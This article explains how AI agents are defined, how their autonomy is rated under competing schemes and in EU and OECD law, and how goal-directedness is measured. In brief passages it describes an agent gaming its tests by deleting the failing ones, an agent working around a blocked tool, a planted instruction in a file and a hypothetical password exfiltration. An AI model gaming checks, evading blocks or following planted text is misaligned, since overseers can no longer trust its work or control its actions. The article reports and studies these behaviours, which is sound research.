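# Defining and measuring autonomous goal-directed AI agents, and the calls to pause their development

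## What an AI agent is and what acting on its own initiative means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or other means of affecting its surroundings. A program that repairs software, books a trip or works through a company's email is an agent because it takes step after step until the job ends, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers try to measure how much these systems do without human direction, whether they pursue goals, and how large a job they can finish alone. Their results also matter in the political dispute over whether companies should pause developing more capable systems.

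Published definitions of an agent differ, but nearly all mention autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction or approval. The word covers several things, which are easiest to tell apart once the reader knows how an agent works.

### From language model to agent

A language model on its own can only produce text. Ordinary software around it, called a scaffold or harness, lets it act repeatedly, use tools and keep notes. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes Claude Code, the company's programming agent, as software of this kind that provides the tools and manages what the model sees.

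The model and the scaffold work together in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is a short structured text naming a tool and what to do with it. The scaffold carries out any such request, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user with no further request. The model acts on the computer only through the requests that the scaffold carries out.

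Anthropic illustrates the loop with a small example in its documentation. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The tests are short programs that check whether the code in that file works as it should. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the scaffold returns three failures. In the second, it requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file. In the third, it requests a change to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth turn contains only text reporting that the bug is fixed, so the loop ends.

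The model's own output ended that run. An operator can also limit the number of turns or the money spent, and a limit of two turns would have stopped the job before the repair. Without limits, an agent given an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase" can keep going for a long time.

### Three things "without human input" can mean

If someone says this agent fixed the tests without human input, they could mean that nobody approved each step, that the agent chose how to fix them, or that it chose fixing them as its goal. Each of these claims requires separate evidence.

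**The user did not approve each step.** The scaffold could have waited for the user's approval before executing each edit and command the model requested, as Claude Code does in its manual mode. In current versions, though, Anthropic has interactive sessions start in a different mode, where a second automatic system reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. The same model making the same repair to auth.ts can therefore need a person's consent on one machine but not on another, depending on the settings.

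People who let an agent act without approving each step may still be watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by the 750th session. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They had moved from checking each step beforehand to intervening when something went wrong. Manual approval was still the default when Anthropic collected these figures, so they probably understate how often agents now run without it.

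**Self-chosen means** are steps that nobody asked for, taken towards an end that somebody assigned. The user did not tell the agent to run the tests first, which files to open or which line to change. ("Chosen" here means that the model's output, rather than a person's instruction, determined the step. It implies nothing about an inner life.) Delegation would be pointless if the agent chose none of its own steps. Chai and Railton (2025) point out in *Agency in Humans and AI* that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way.

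An agent differs from other automation in that the model chooses the steps. A programmer could write a script that runs a program's tests, sends any failures to a language model and pastes the answer into the code. No person would approve the steps, but the programmer would have chosen their order. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls such a system a workflow and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process.

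Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and judged whether the person or the agent had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which settle what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average. These figures depend on the model's judgment of who decided what, and they cover only interactive sessions. Agents in unattended pipelines may well decide more.

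The remaining 30% of planning decisions can include what counts as done. An agent that takes "fix the failing tests" to mean "make the tests pass" has interpreted its assignment rather than replaced it. But the more loosely a person states the goal, the more of it the agent fills in, and there is no sharp line between interpreting a goal and replacing it.

A **self-chosen end** is an outcome the system pursues although nobody assigned it. A candidate would be an agent copying a password to an outside server halfway through the repair, and again during unrelated jobs, when neither the user nor the tests have any use for this. A single odd action would be weak evidence because it could have other explanations. The tests might need the password to reach a database, in which case copying it was a means. A file the agent opened might contain a planted instruction, in which case an outsider assigned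 the end. The model might also have made a mistake.

Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of current AI agents, while the systems can choose sub-goals and plans. They add that agency does not require goals to be set from outside, since humans and other natural agents also form and revise their goals.

A system can score high on autonomy without having a goal of its own. Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, and trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, but both served goals that people had. Starting work unprompted does not show that a system has its own goal either. In the simplest arrangement that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, a user's prompt starts the run, and the run stops when the model judges the task complete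 or needs more information. A developer can have a timer start the run instead, but the goal is still the developer's. A system could also pursue a goal of its own with little autonomy, through steps that a person approves one at a time, provided each step looked harmless.

### Where a system's goals come from

The most obvious source of an agent's goal is the user's instruction. A user who writes "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" is asking for a specific result, but also has an unstated purpose, which is to make the program work.

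The developer's standing rules also supply and limit an agent's goals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from businesses that build on the model, instructions from users, and defaults that context can displace. Text from tools, files and web pages has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some, so the agent should not obey a line planted in auth.ts that tells it to send off a password.

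The same document allows a model to pursue only the goals that its applicable instructions entail. The model must not adopt self-preservation, evading shutdown, or gathering computing power, data or credentials as goals for their own sake, and may consider them only where they are strictly instrumental to following instructions. Within an assignment, the user and the model should share an understanding of which sub-goals are allowed, which side effects are acceptable and when the model must pause. OpenAI therefore lets a model choose its own means within an agreed scope, but not its own ends. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company does not want its models to autonomously pursue even the benefit of humanity.

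Instructions of both kinds reach a running agent as text, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job nears that limit, the scaffold replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early on may be lost, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file, which the scaffold sends again with every request. An agent that breaks a restriction three hours into a job may no longer have that restriction in its input.

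Training is the remaining source, and the hardest to inspect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) explains reinforcement learning as a process in which a learner observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to act so that the total reward is as large as possible. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where r₁ is the reward after the first step and r_T after the last.

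A coding agent in training might receive a reward of 1 if all tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. It can earn the 1 either by repairing the program or by deleting the tests that fail. If repair works in four attempts out of ten and deletion always works, the expected reward is 0.4 for repair and 1 for deletion. Training makes the steps in each rewarded attempt more likely next time, whichever method the agent used, so it will reinforce deletion if the agent ever tries it.

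Reward hacking means scoring well on a task by means that the person who set it would reject. A model can do this out of habit, without having reward as a goal or representing reward at all, and the habit can persist after training, when rewards are no longer given. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in situations that training did not cover.

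Reward hacking is hard to classify as a choice of means or a choice of ends. An agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the program has certainly chosen its own means. It may also have its own end, a good score rather than a working program, but we cannot tell from one deletion, because an agent that read its instructions crudely would do the same thing.

### Capability, propensity and permission

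Whether an agent can delete the tests, whether it tends to, and whether it is allowed to are three independent questions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. Permission is what the system is allowed to do, whether a written rule or a technical barrier sets the limit.

An assessor can learn little from a capability test about an agent's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, because an agent may be able to delete a file and almost never do it. To measure propensity, a tester has to make the harmful option available but unnecessary. *PropensityBench* (2025) does this by giving an agent a task and two kinds of tool, one safe and one harmful, either of which can complete the task. If the agent hasn't completed the task, further messages pressure it. An agent that then picks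 the harmful tool does so even though the safe one would have worked.

Capability and propensity also affect success differently. In standard models of capability, a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), which always rises with ability. But too much of a propensity such as caution can do as much damage as too little. A reckless agent overwrites files it should have checked, and an overly cautious one asks so many questions that it never finishes. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore gives each test item a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and estimates a system's propensity from how it performs against these intervals. The mathematical model in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) includes a standard capability model as a special case, so one framework can measure both.

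Propensity also depends on circumstances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it under the conditions in which the agent will work, and concludes that the less a deployer knows about those conditions, the more evaluation has to fall back on capability.

Limits on what an agent may do can be enforced by software or only stated in its instructions. Claude Code's operator can block a tool outright. Anthropic reports that the model then receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or says that it could not proceed. The different approach may be a legitimate alternative or a way around the block. Enforced limits can also have gaps. Bolin notes that the sandbox confining Codex's command-line tool does not cover tools that users connect from elsewhere.

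A model's behaviour can't be inferred from its written rules alone, because it may not follow them. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the later GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. The tests cover many rules with a small set of scenarios, so the figures show that models sometimes break the rules, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

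### What an assessor has to settle

Anyone judging a particular system first has to define "agent" and rate the system's autonomy, because every later finding depends on what those terms cover. The next step is to assess goal-directedness, meaning how far the system's behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome, and which outcome. The assessor then measures how long a task the system can finish alone, counted in the hours a person would need. This figure comes from test tasks, so the assessor must also ask what those tasks leave out of real work. After these steps, the assessor can interpret an incident and say whether the system lacked approval, chose its means or pursued an end that nobody gave it.

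The other questions are about how to act on the answers. Does the autonomy assessors can demonstrate support an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe? What level of ability, stated in advance, should lead a developer or government to stop development? Which of the competing calls for a pause, if any, does the evidence justify?

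## Choosing a definition and rating a system's autonomy

Whether a system counts as an agent depends on the definition, and some well-known definitions include a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected seven definitions from the computer science literature, and comparing four of them is enough to see how much the choice matters.

### What the definitions let in

The broadest definition of an agent comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which includes anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it. To separate agents from ordinary programs, Franklin and Graesser (1997) added that an autonomous agent acts over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it senses later. Wooldridge (1999) defined agents as computer systems that can act autonomously in some environment to meet their design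 objectives. In a paper for OpenAI, Shavit and colleagues (2023) described agentic systems as ones whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance.

A thermostat meets Russell and Norvig's definition, since it senses the temperature and switches the heating. A digital thermostat also meets Wooldridge's, since it achieves its design objective, such as a room at 19 degrees, without anyone approving each switch. It doesn't meet the definition of Shavit and colleagues, because the manufacturer fixed in advance what it does at every temperature.

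A chess program is harder to classify. It meets Russell and Norvig's definition if receiving the opponent's moves counts as sensing, and Wooldridge's if a chessboard counts as an environment. Whether anyone specified its behaviour in advance depends on what "behaviour" means. The OECD's *What is AI?*, which explains the definition its member countries agreed on, uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules, which were enough for it to make legal moves but not good ones. Its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue. Its programmers therefore specified how it searched, but not which moves it made. A single game also may not count as an extended period.

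The coding agent that repaired auth.ts fairly clearly meets all three definitions, since it worked towards the user's goal through steps that nobody had written out.

Whether a system meets Franklin and Graesser's definition depends on what "its own agenda" means. If an agenda can be any target, including one that people set, all three examples qualify. The thermostat's heating changes its next temperature reading, and the chess program's move changes the next position it faces. If the agenda must be an end the system chose itself, none qualifies on the facts given. Neither interpretation separates the coding agent from the thermostat, which is odd for a definition meant to exclude ordinary programs.

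Shavit and colleagues' definition is probably the most useful of the four for judging current AI agents, because it is the only one that clearly includes the coding agent and clearly excludes the thermostat. But it does not specify whether a person approves the agent's steps or who chose the goal.

None of the four requires a mind, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explicitly say that agents need not have humanlike mental states. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, doubt that AI systems have "agency", because philosophers commonly explain an agent's actions by its beliefs and desires, and AI systems are not known to have any. They prefer to talk about autonomy, and they define an AI agent as software that can create plans to suit its context in non-deterministic environments. The thermostat doesn't meet this definition either, because it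 makes no plans.

### Three ways to rate autonomy

A definition gives a yes-or-no answer, but an assessor also needs to know how much a system does on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They adapted their autonomy levels from the car industry's self-driving scale. The table paraphrases their levels for three of the dimensions.

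| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Pursues no goal, so is not an agent | Performs no task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone; a person directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks alone; a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
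| 3 | Does most tasks alone; needs a person's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that call on different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances; a person oversees it outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Works across most domains of human thought |
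| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Does all of the above, generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Performs every human cognitive task |

Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and its level depends on two things. One is the system's impact, which runs from observation only (0) through minor (1) and intermediate (2) to comprehensive (3). The other is the kind of environment, which can be simulated (1), mediated (2) or physical (3). In a mediated environment the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out the combinations in a grid, which reduces to a short formula. With impact i and environment e, the efficacy level is

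E = i + e − 1 when i is at least 1, and E = 0 when i is 0.

Comprehensive control of a simulation therefore gets the same rating, 3, as a minor impact on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid as a rough guide whose weights may need adjusting.

They call the four ratings together an agentic profile. They gave an autonomy level of 3 to both AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, when it had tools to use. AlphaGo rates lower on the other dimensions, with 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, compared with 3, 4 and 3 for Claude. A Waymo driverless taxi has a higher autonomy level than either, 4, but rates only 2 for generality.

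Self-chosen ends appear in the scales only at the top level of goal complexity, level 5, but that level would be a poor way to detect them. It combines generating goals with interpreting vague objectives, and an agent that works out what "improve this codebase" means is already doing some interpreting. It also requires all the abilities of the lower levels. An agent that kept copying passwords for no assigned purpose might have a self-chosen end, but the end would be simple, and the scale would not put the agent at level 5.

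*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead rates an agent's autonomy by the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. The user can be a person or another AI system. Each role requires the developer to provide certain controls. The paper's examples reflect products as of June 2025.

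| Level and role | What the user does | Required controls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A request or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over at any point | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no | Gemini Deep Research |
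| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles, supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set | Devin |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single imaginary agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 3 it drafts a plan, revises it after the user's comments and checks its references with the user. At level 5 it returns a finished report with its own data analysis, and the user can stop it but not redirect it. The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design decision and doesn't simply follow from capability.

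They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention (in a loose sense that covers machines) and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. Another agent might have many tools but little autonomy because it asks its user for advice at every turn.

Mitchell and colleagues rate a program by how much the model's output determines what the program does, using a five-level scale adapted from Roucher and colleagues (2024). In a "simple processor", the lowest level, the software only displays or passes on the model's text. In a "router", the model's output selects one of several paths that a programmer wrote. At the "tool call" level, it selects a function to run and the function's inputs. In a "multi-step agent", it also determines whether the program continues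 and what it does next, although people still decide which functions exist. A "fully autonomous agent" creates and runs new code, and Mitchell and colleagues consider the system to be in control at this level. They argue that each transfer of control to the system increases the risks to people, and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

However, they describe that top level in two ways. Their table requires only that the model create and run new code, while their text adds that it does so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, routinely writes and runs code but should be unable to exceed its constraints. It is therefore fully autonomous according to the table but not the text. This difference matters a lot if the label determines whether anyone may build the agent.

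### One model in two deployments

Suppose a company uses one model in two ways. During the day, a programmer pastes code into a chat window, reads the suggested fix and decides whether to use it. At night, the same model runs in a scaffold with access to all the company's code. It works through a list of reported bugs, tests its fixes and publishes them to the live service. Nobody approves the fixes before they reach customers, and the staff read the log in the morning.

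On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, the chat assistant resembles ChatGPT-3.5, which they rated 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. A newer model that reasons at length before answering might get a 4 for goal complexity, even in a chat window. The overnight agent gets a 4 for autonomy if an engineer takes over when something abnormal happens, and a 5 if nobody does. Its goal complexity is 4 because it has to order and balance many repairs, and its generality is still 3 because the model hasn't changed.

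The agent's efficacy is hard to rate. Its changes reach customers without passing through a person, so its environment isn't mediated. But it handles no tangible objects, so by the published description its environment isn't physical either. Its impact is intermediate, so it gets a 3 if we call the environment mediated and a 4 if we call it physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude with tools a 3 because it acted mainly in a mediated environment and could sometimes reach further. For an agent that could interrupt a payment service overnight, 4 seems the better fit. In their account, physical environments are distinct because changes persist and nobody can simply reset them, which is also true of a failed payment.

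On Feng and colleagues' scale, the programmer using the chat assistant is an operator (level 1). The overnight agent's staff are approvers (level 4) if it stops to ask for a missing password, and observers (level 5) if it has no way to ask for anything. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the chat assistant is a simple processor and the overnight agent is fully autonomous, at least according to their table.

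The schemes all rate the overnight agent as the more autonomous of the two, but their ratings differ in less obvious cases. Two such cases are the same coding agent with a person approving every command, and a nightly program in which the model reads each new bug report and sends it to one of two teams. The ratings below come from applying the published criteria to these imaginary cases.

| Deployment | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy (0–5) | Feng and colleagues, user's role (1–5) | Mitchell and colleagues, control ceded (five levels) |
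|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 2 | Operator (1) | Simple processor (lowest) |
| Coding agent, with a person approving every command | 2 | Operator or collaborator (1 or 2) | Fully autonomous agent (highest) |
| Coding agent overnight, publishing alone | 4 or 5 | Approver or observer (4 or 5) | Fully autonomous agent (highest) |
| Nightly sorting of bug reports | 1 | Observer (5) | Router (second lowest) |

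The coding agent with approvals is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which rates how the system works, because the model writes and runs code whether or not someone has to click "yes" first. It is near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale, which rates the deployment, so adding approvals lowers the level even though the model and tools stay the same. The sorting program is near the bottom of the first scale, because the model only chooses between two paths that a programmer laid down, and at the top of the second, because the user takes no part and so counts as an observer.

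Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy levels mix the range of tasks a system does alone with the amount of oversight it gets. The sorting program gets a 1 because it does only one task, although nobody oversees it. An assessor who saw only the number might conclude that someone oversees the program.

Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate approval, means and ends. Feng and colleagues mostly measure how far a system acts without approval. Mitchell and colleagues measure how far the model determines the means. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention self-chosen ends in the top level of goal complexity, but they give no test for them. (Formal measures of whether a system pursues a goal are a separate subject.)

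The phrase "fully autonomous" causes the same trouble. For Feng and colleagues, it means the user can't take part except by switching the agent off. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use it for AI that can develop its own objectives and lacks responsible human oversight. Their title resembles Mitchell and colleagues', but the two papers oppose different systems. For example, the overnight coding agent meets the criterion in Mitchell and colleagues' table, but nothing suggests that it develops its own objectives.

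A rating therefore means little without a description of the deployment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that new tools, memory or permissions can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same, and they see a case for reassessing each deployment regularly. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an independent body would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate and require the developer to renew it.

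One proposed way to check an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The tester picks a success threshold and first lets the agent attempt the tasks with no help. If it reaches the threshold, it is at level 5. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with a user who only gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and keeps increasing the user's involvement until the agent reaches the threshold. The least involvement the agent needs determines its level.

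This procedure fits badly with the paper's claim that autonomy is separate from capability. If two agents have identical controls but one is built on a weaker model, that agent will need more help to reach the threshold and will receive a lower autonomy level, even though the design decisions were the same. Easier tasks would also raise both agents' levels. The test provides useful information about how much help an agent needs, but a user may be more or less involved than that in practice.

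### Autonomy in official definitions

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for explicit or implicit objectives. It adds that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy", where autonomy is the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement after humans have delegated that autonomy to it.

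When OECD member countries revised the definition in 2023, they deleted the words "human-defined" before "objectives". The OECD still maintains that a system's objectives can always be traced back to a human who started its development, though some systems develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. It also acknowledges that when a model learns from data, its engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in the data. An objective can therefore trace back to people who never intended it and don't know it is there, so tracing it to them would not show that anyone assigned it.

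The European Union's AI Act uses similar words, but to decide which systems the law covers. Its definition, which Conventus Law's *EU* quotes in full and calls opaque, covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, a system that needs full manual control falls outside the definition, while one capable of some independent action can qualify. The chat assistant and the overnight coding agent both meet this requirement, so the definition does not distinguish them.

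A thermostat acts independently enough but would fail another condition. Linklaters' *AI know it when AI see it* reports that the guidelines exclude basic data processing and systems that follow predefined rules, because these do not learn, reason or model as AI does. This exclusion could also cover a chess program built on rules its engineers wrote. The OECD, however, uses Deep Blue to illustrate how an AI system can reason with knowledge that people supplied. Two definitions with almost the same wording may therefore classify the same program differently.

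The AI Act does not define an agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* notes that people use the term inconsistently, but finds broad agreement that an agent must at least process input from its environment and take actions that may affect it, a minimum that a thermostat also meets. It adds that an agent will "typically" be an AI system under the Act, and that it is difficult to be more precise about a term with no legal definition. In November 2025, *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the EU lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. By May 2026, the law firm ECIJA was telling readers in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026)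 that the Act fully covers AI agents, which is a stronger claim than the Commission's "typically".

A later OECD working paper, from February 2026, has four levels of "action autonomy", according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. At the lowest level, the system only recommends and a person decides whether to act. At the second, it acts if a person approves, at the third it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts without human involvement. This scale is clear about approval, and it would rate the overnight coding agent at or near the top. The paper uses "agency" for other capacities, including formulating goals independently and adapting strategy over the long term. In its account, a thermostat can have autonomy without agency. Feng and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, but under their definition a system's agency increases when a developer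 adds a tool. A company that tells a regulator its product has "high agency" could therefore mean that the product connects to many programs or that it sets its own goals.

### The dispute over the word "agent"

Regulators also define "agent" differently. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data protection authority, compares several of their definitions. Spain's data protection authority defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to achieve objectives. The United Kingdom's describes an agent as software or a system that can carry out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy. Only the British description covers a robot vacuum cleaner. An ordinary chatbot that only answers questions arguably satisfies both, although most researchers would exclude it. A company's list of the agents it operates will therefore depend on whose guidance it follows.

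The confusion also wastes researchers' time. For *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) searched for work on governing agentic AI and narrowed more than 3,000 results to about 995 papers on AI governance. They discarded 552 of these for covering "autonomous" physical devices such as cars and drones, and after further exclusions they reviewed 21. They warn that a mistaken definition can lead policymakers to the wrong approach.

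Safety tests are less useful when "autonomous" is vaguely defined. Feng and colleagues criticise developers' safety frameworks for relying on examples of complex tasks that a system might complete alone, such as generating its own revenue. Suppose one agent can earn money unaided and another can do so only if a user clicks "approve". Only the first would pass a test of unaided completion, but Feng and colleagues consider their risks similar, since a user could simply click.

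Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, argues that inconsistent use of the term has become too serious a problem to ignore. Bent describes two papers from the same AI conference that both had "agents" in their titles. In one, the agents were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while in the other they were systems trained by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. Benchmark designers also base their tests on their own ideas of an agent, often without stating them, so their results are hard to compare or reproduce.

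Bent wants to keep the word "agent" but restrict its use. A system would qualify only if it changes its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursues goals by planning over several steps and adjusting to circumstances, and maintains a representation of its environment's state that persists between interactions. Qualifying systems then get a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, consistency over time, learning and autonomy. Simple chatbots and classifiers don't qualify, but a standard robot vacuum cleaner does, with threshold ratings for goal-directed behaviour and environmental interaction.

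Bent considers several objections. One is that a loose term lets researchers explore different approaches under a common heading, while a strict definition might exclude valuable work. Bent accepts that looseness once helped but thinks the term is now so broad that it obstructs discussion. Others may object that five dimensions oversimplify complex systems, and Bent answers that researchers can add more. The hardest objection to meet seems to be the practical one that nobody has the authority to impose vocabulary on a decentralised field, where researchers have used "agent" in conflicting ways for more than 50 years. Bent hopes that people will adopt the framework voluntarily because it is useful.

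Past attempts to define "agent" give little reason for that hope. Wooldridge and Jennings warned in 1995 that the word might become a "noise term", though they thought the lack of a single definition was not necessarily a problem. Many more definitions have followed without settling the matter. Bent's own requirements are also open to dispute. An agent must alter its environment "meaningfully", and it must not have a fixed optimisation target. People could disagree about whether a chess program alters anything meaningful and whether winning is a fixed target. Most current agents are language models with tools, which Bent treats as borderline cases that depend on how developers build them.

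Bent recommends that researchers and benchmark designers state which properties they are measuring and to what degree a system has them. This would help even if everyone kept their own definition. For the overnight coding agent, they would report that it plans its own repairs, can publish to a live service and makes changes without anyone's approval. A reader could then judge the risk without first deciding whether to call it an agent.

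## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

An autonomy rating describes how much a system does without people, but not whether its behaviour is aimed at some outcome. The nightly program that sorts bug reports runs unsupervised, but saying that it "wants" each report to reach the right team adds nothing to saying that it sorts them. Describing a coding agent by what it "wants" may add a lot. Most attempts to distinguish the two cases start with the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

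### When a goal helps to predict behaviour

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. His physical stance is a way of predicting the same behaviour from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Dennett holds that an observer may ascribe a goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, without having to show that the system has an inner life.

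*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "start heating when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and easy to use.

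Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. Their program observes a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and weighs two kinds of explanation. If the triangle is a "device", its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. If it is an "agent", it takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from some mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

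P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent explanations gave to the observed moves, and D is the same average for the device explanations.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, A was more than 900 times as large as D. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, D was more than 100 million times as large as A, which favored the device explanation. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device, although a human observer might well say that it wanted to avoid walls. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because the balloon was so hard to reach.

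The result depends on which explanations the tester includes. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. When the test allowed agents only a single goal, the device explanation fitted better, but when agents could change goals, the agent explanation fitted much better. The test also gave random movement a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither explanation predicted it well, because the calculation has to divide all the probability between the two.

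### Measuring how strongly behaviour points to a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the two categories with a scale. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming the system pursues a particular outcome than by assuming it chooses at random.

They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell which side it is on, and moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

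The tester first picks the decision to explain (the mouse's move) and a possible goal (getting the cheese). A utility function expresses the goal in numbers, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next, the tester needs to predict how a mouse with this goal would move. A clumsy mouse may also be after the cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues use a family of predictions that covers every level of competence:

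p(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

When β is 0, the prediction is 50/50, and when β is large, the prediction is that the mouse will almost always go to the cheese. For each average utility a mouse could achieve, the family contains the most random (highest-entropy) rule that achieves it. The tester therefore assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how well it does at getting cheese.

The tester then finds the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does. Here it is ln 2, which gives a probability of exactly 80%. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did. This prediction scores 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the coin-toss prediction scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

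A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that goes there 60% of the time scores only 0.02, because knowing about the cheese barely helps predict where it will go.

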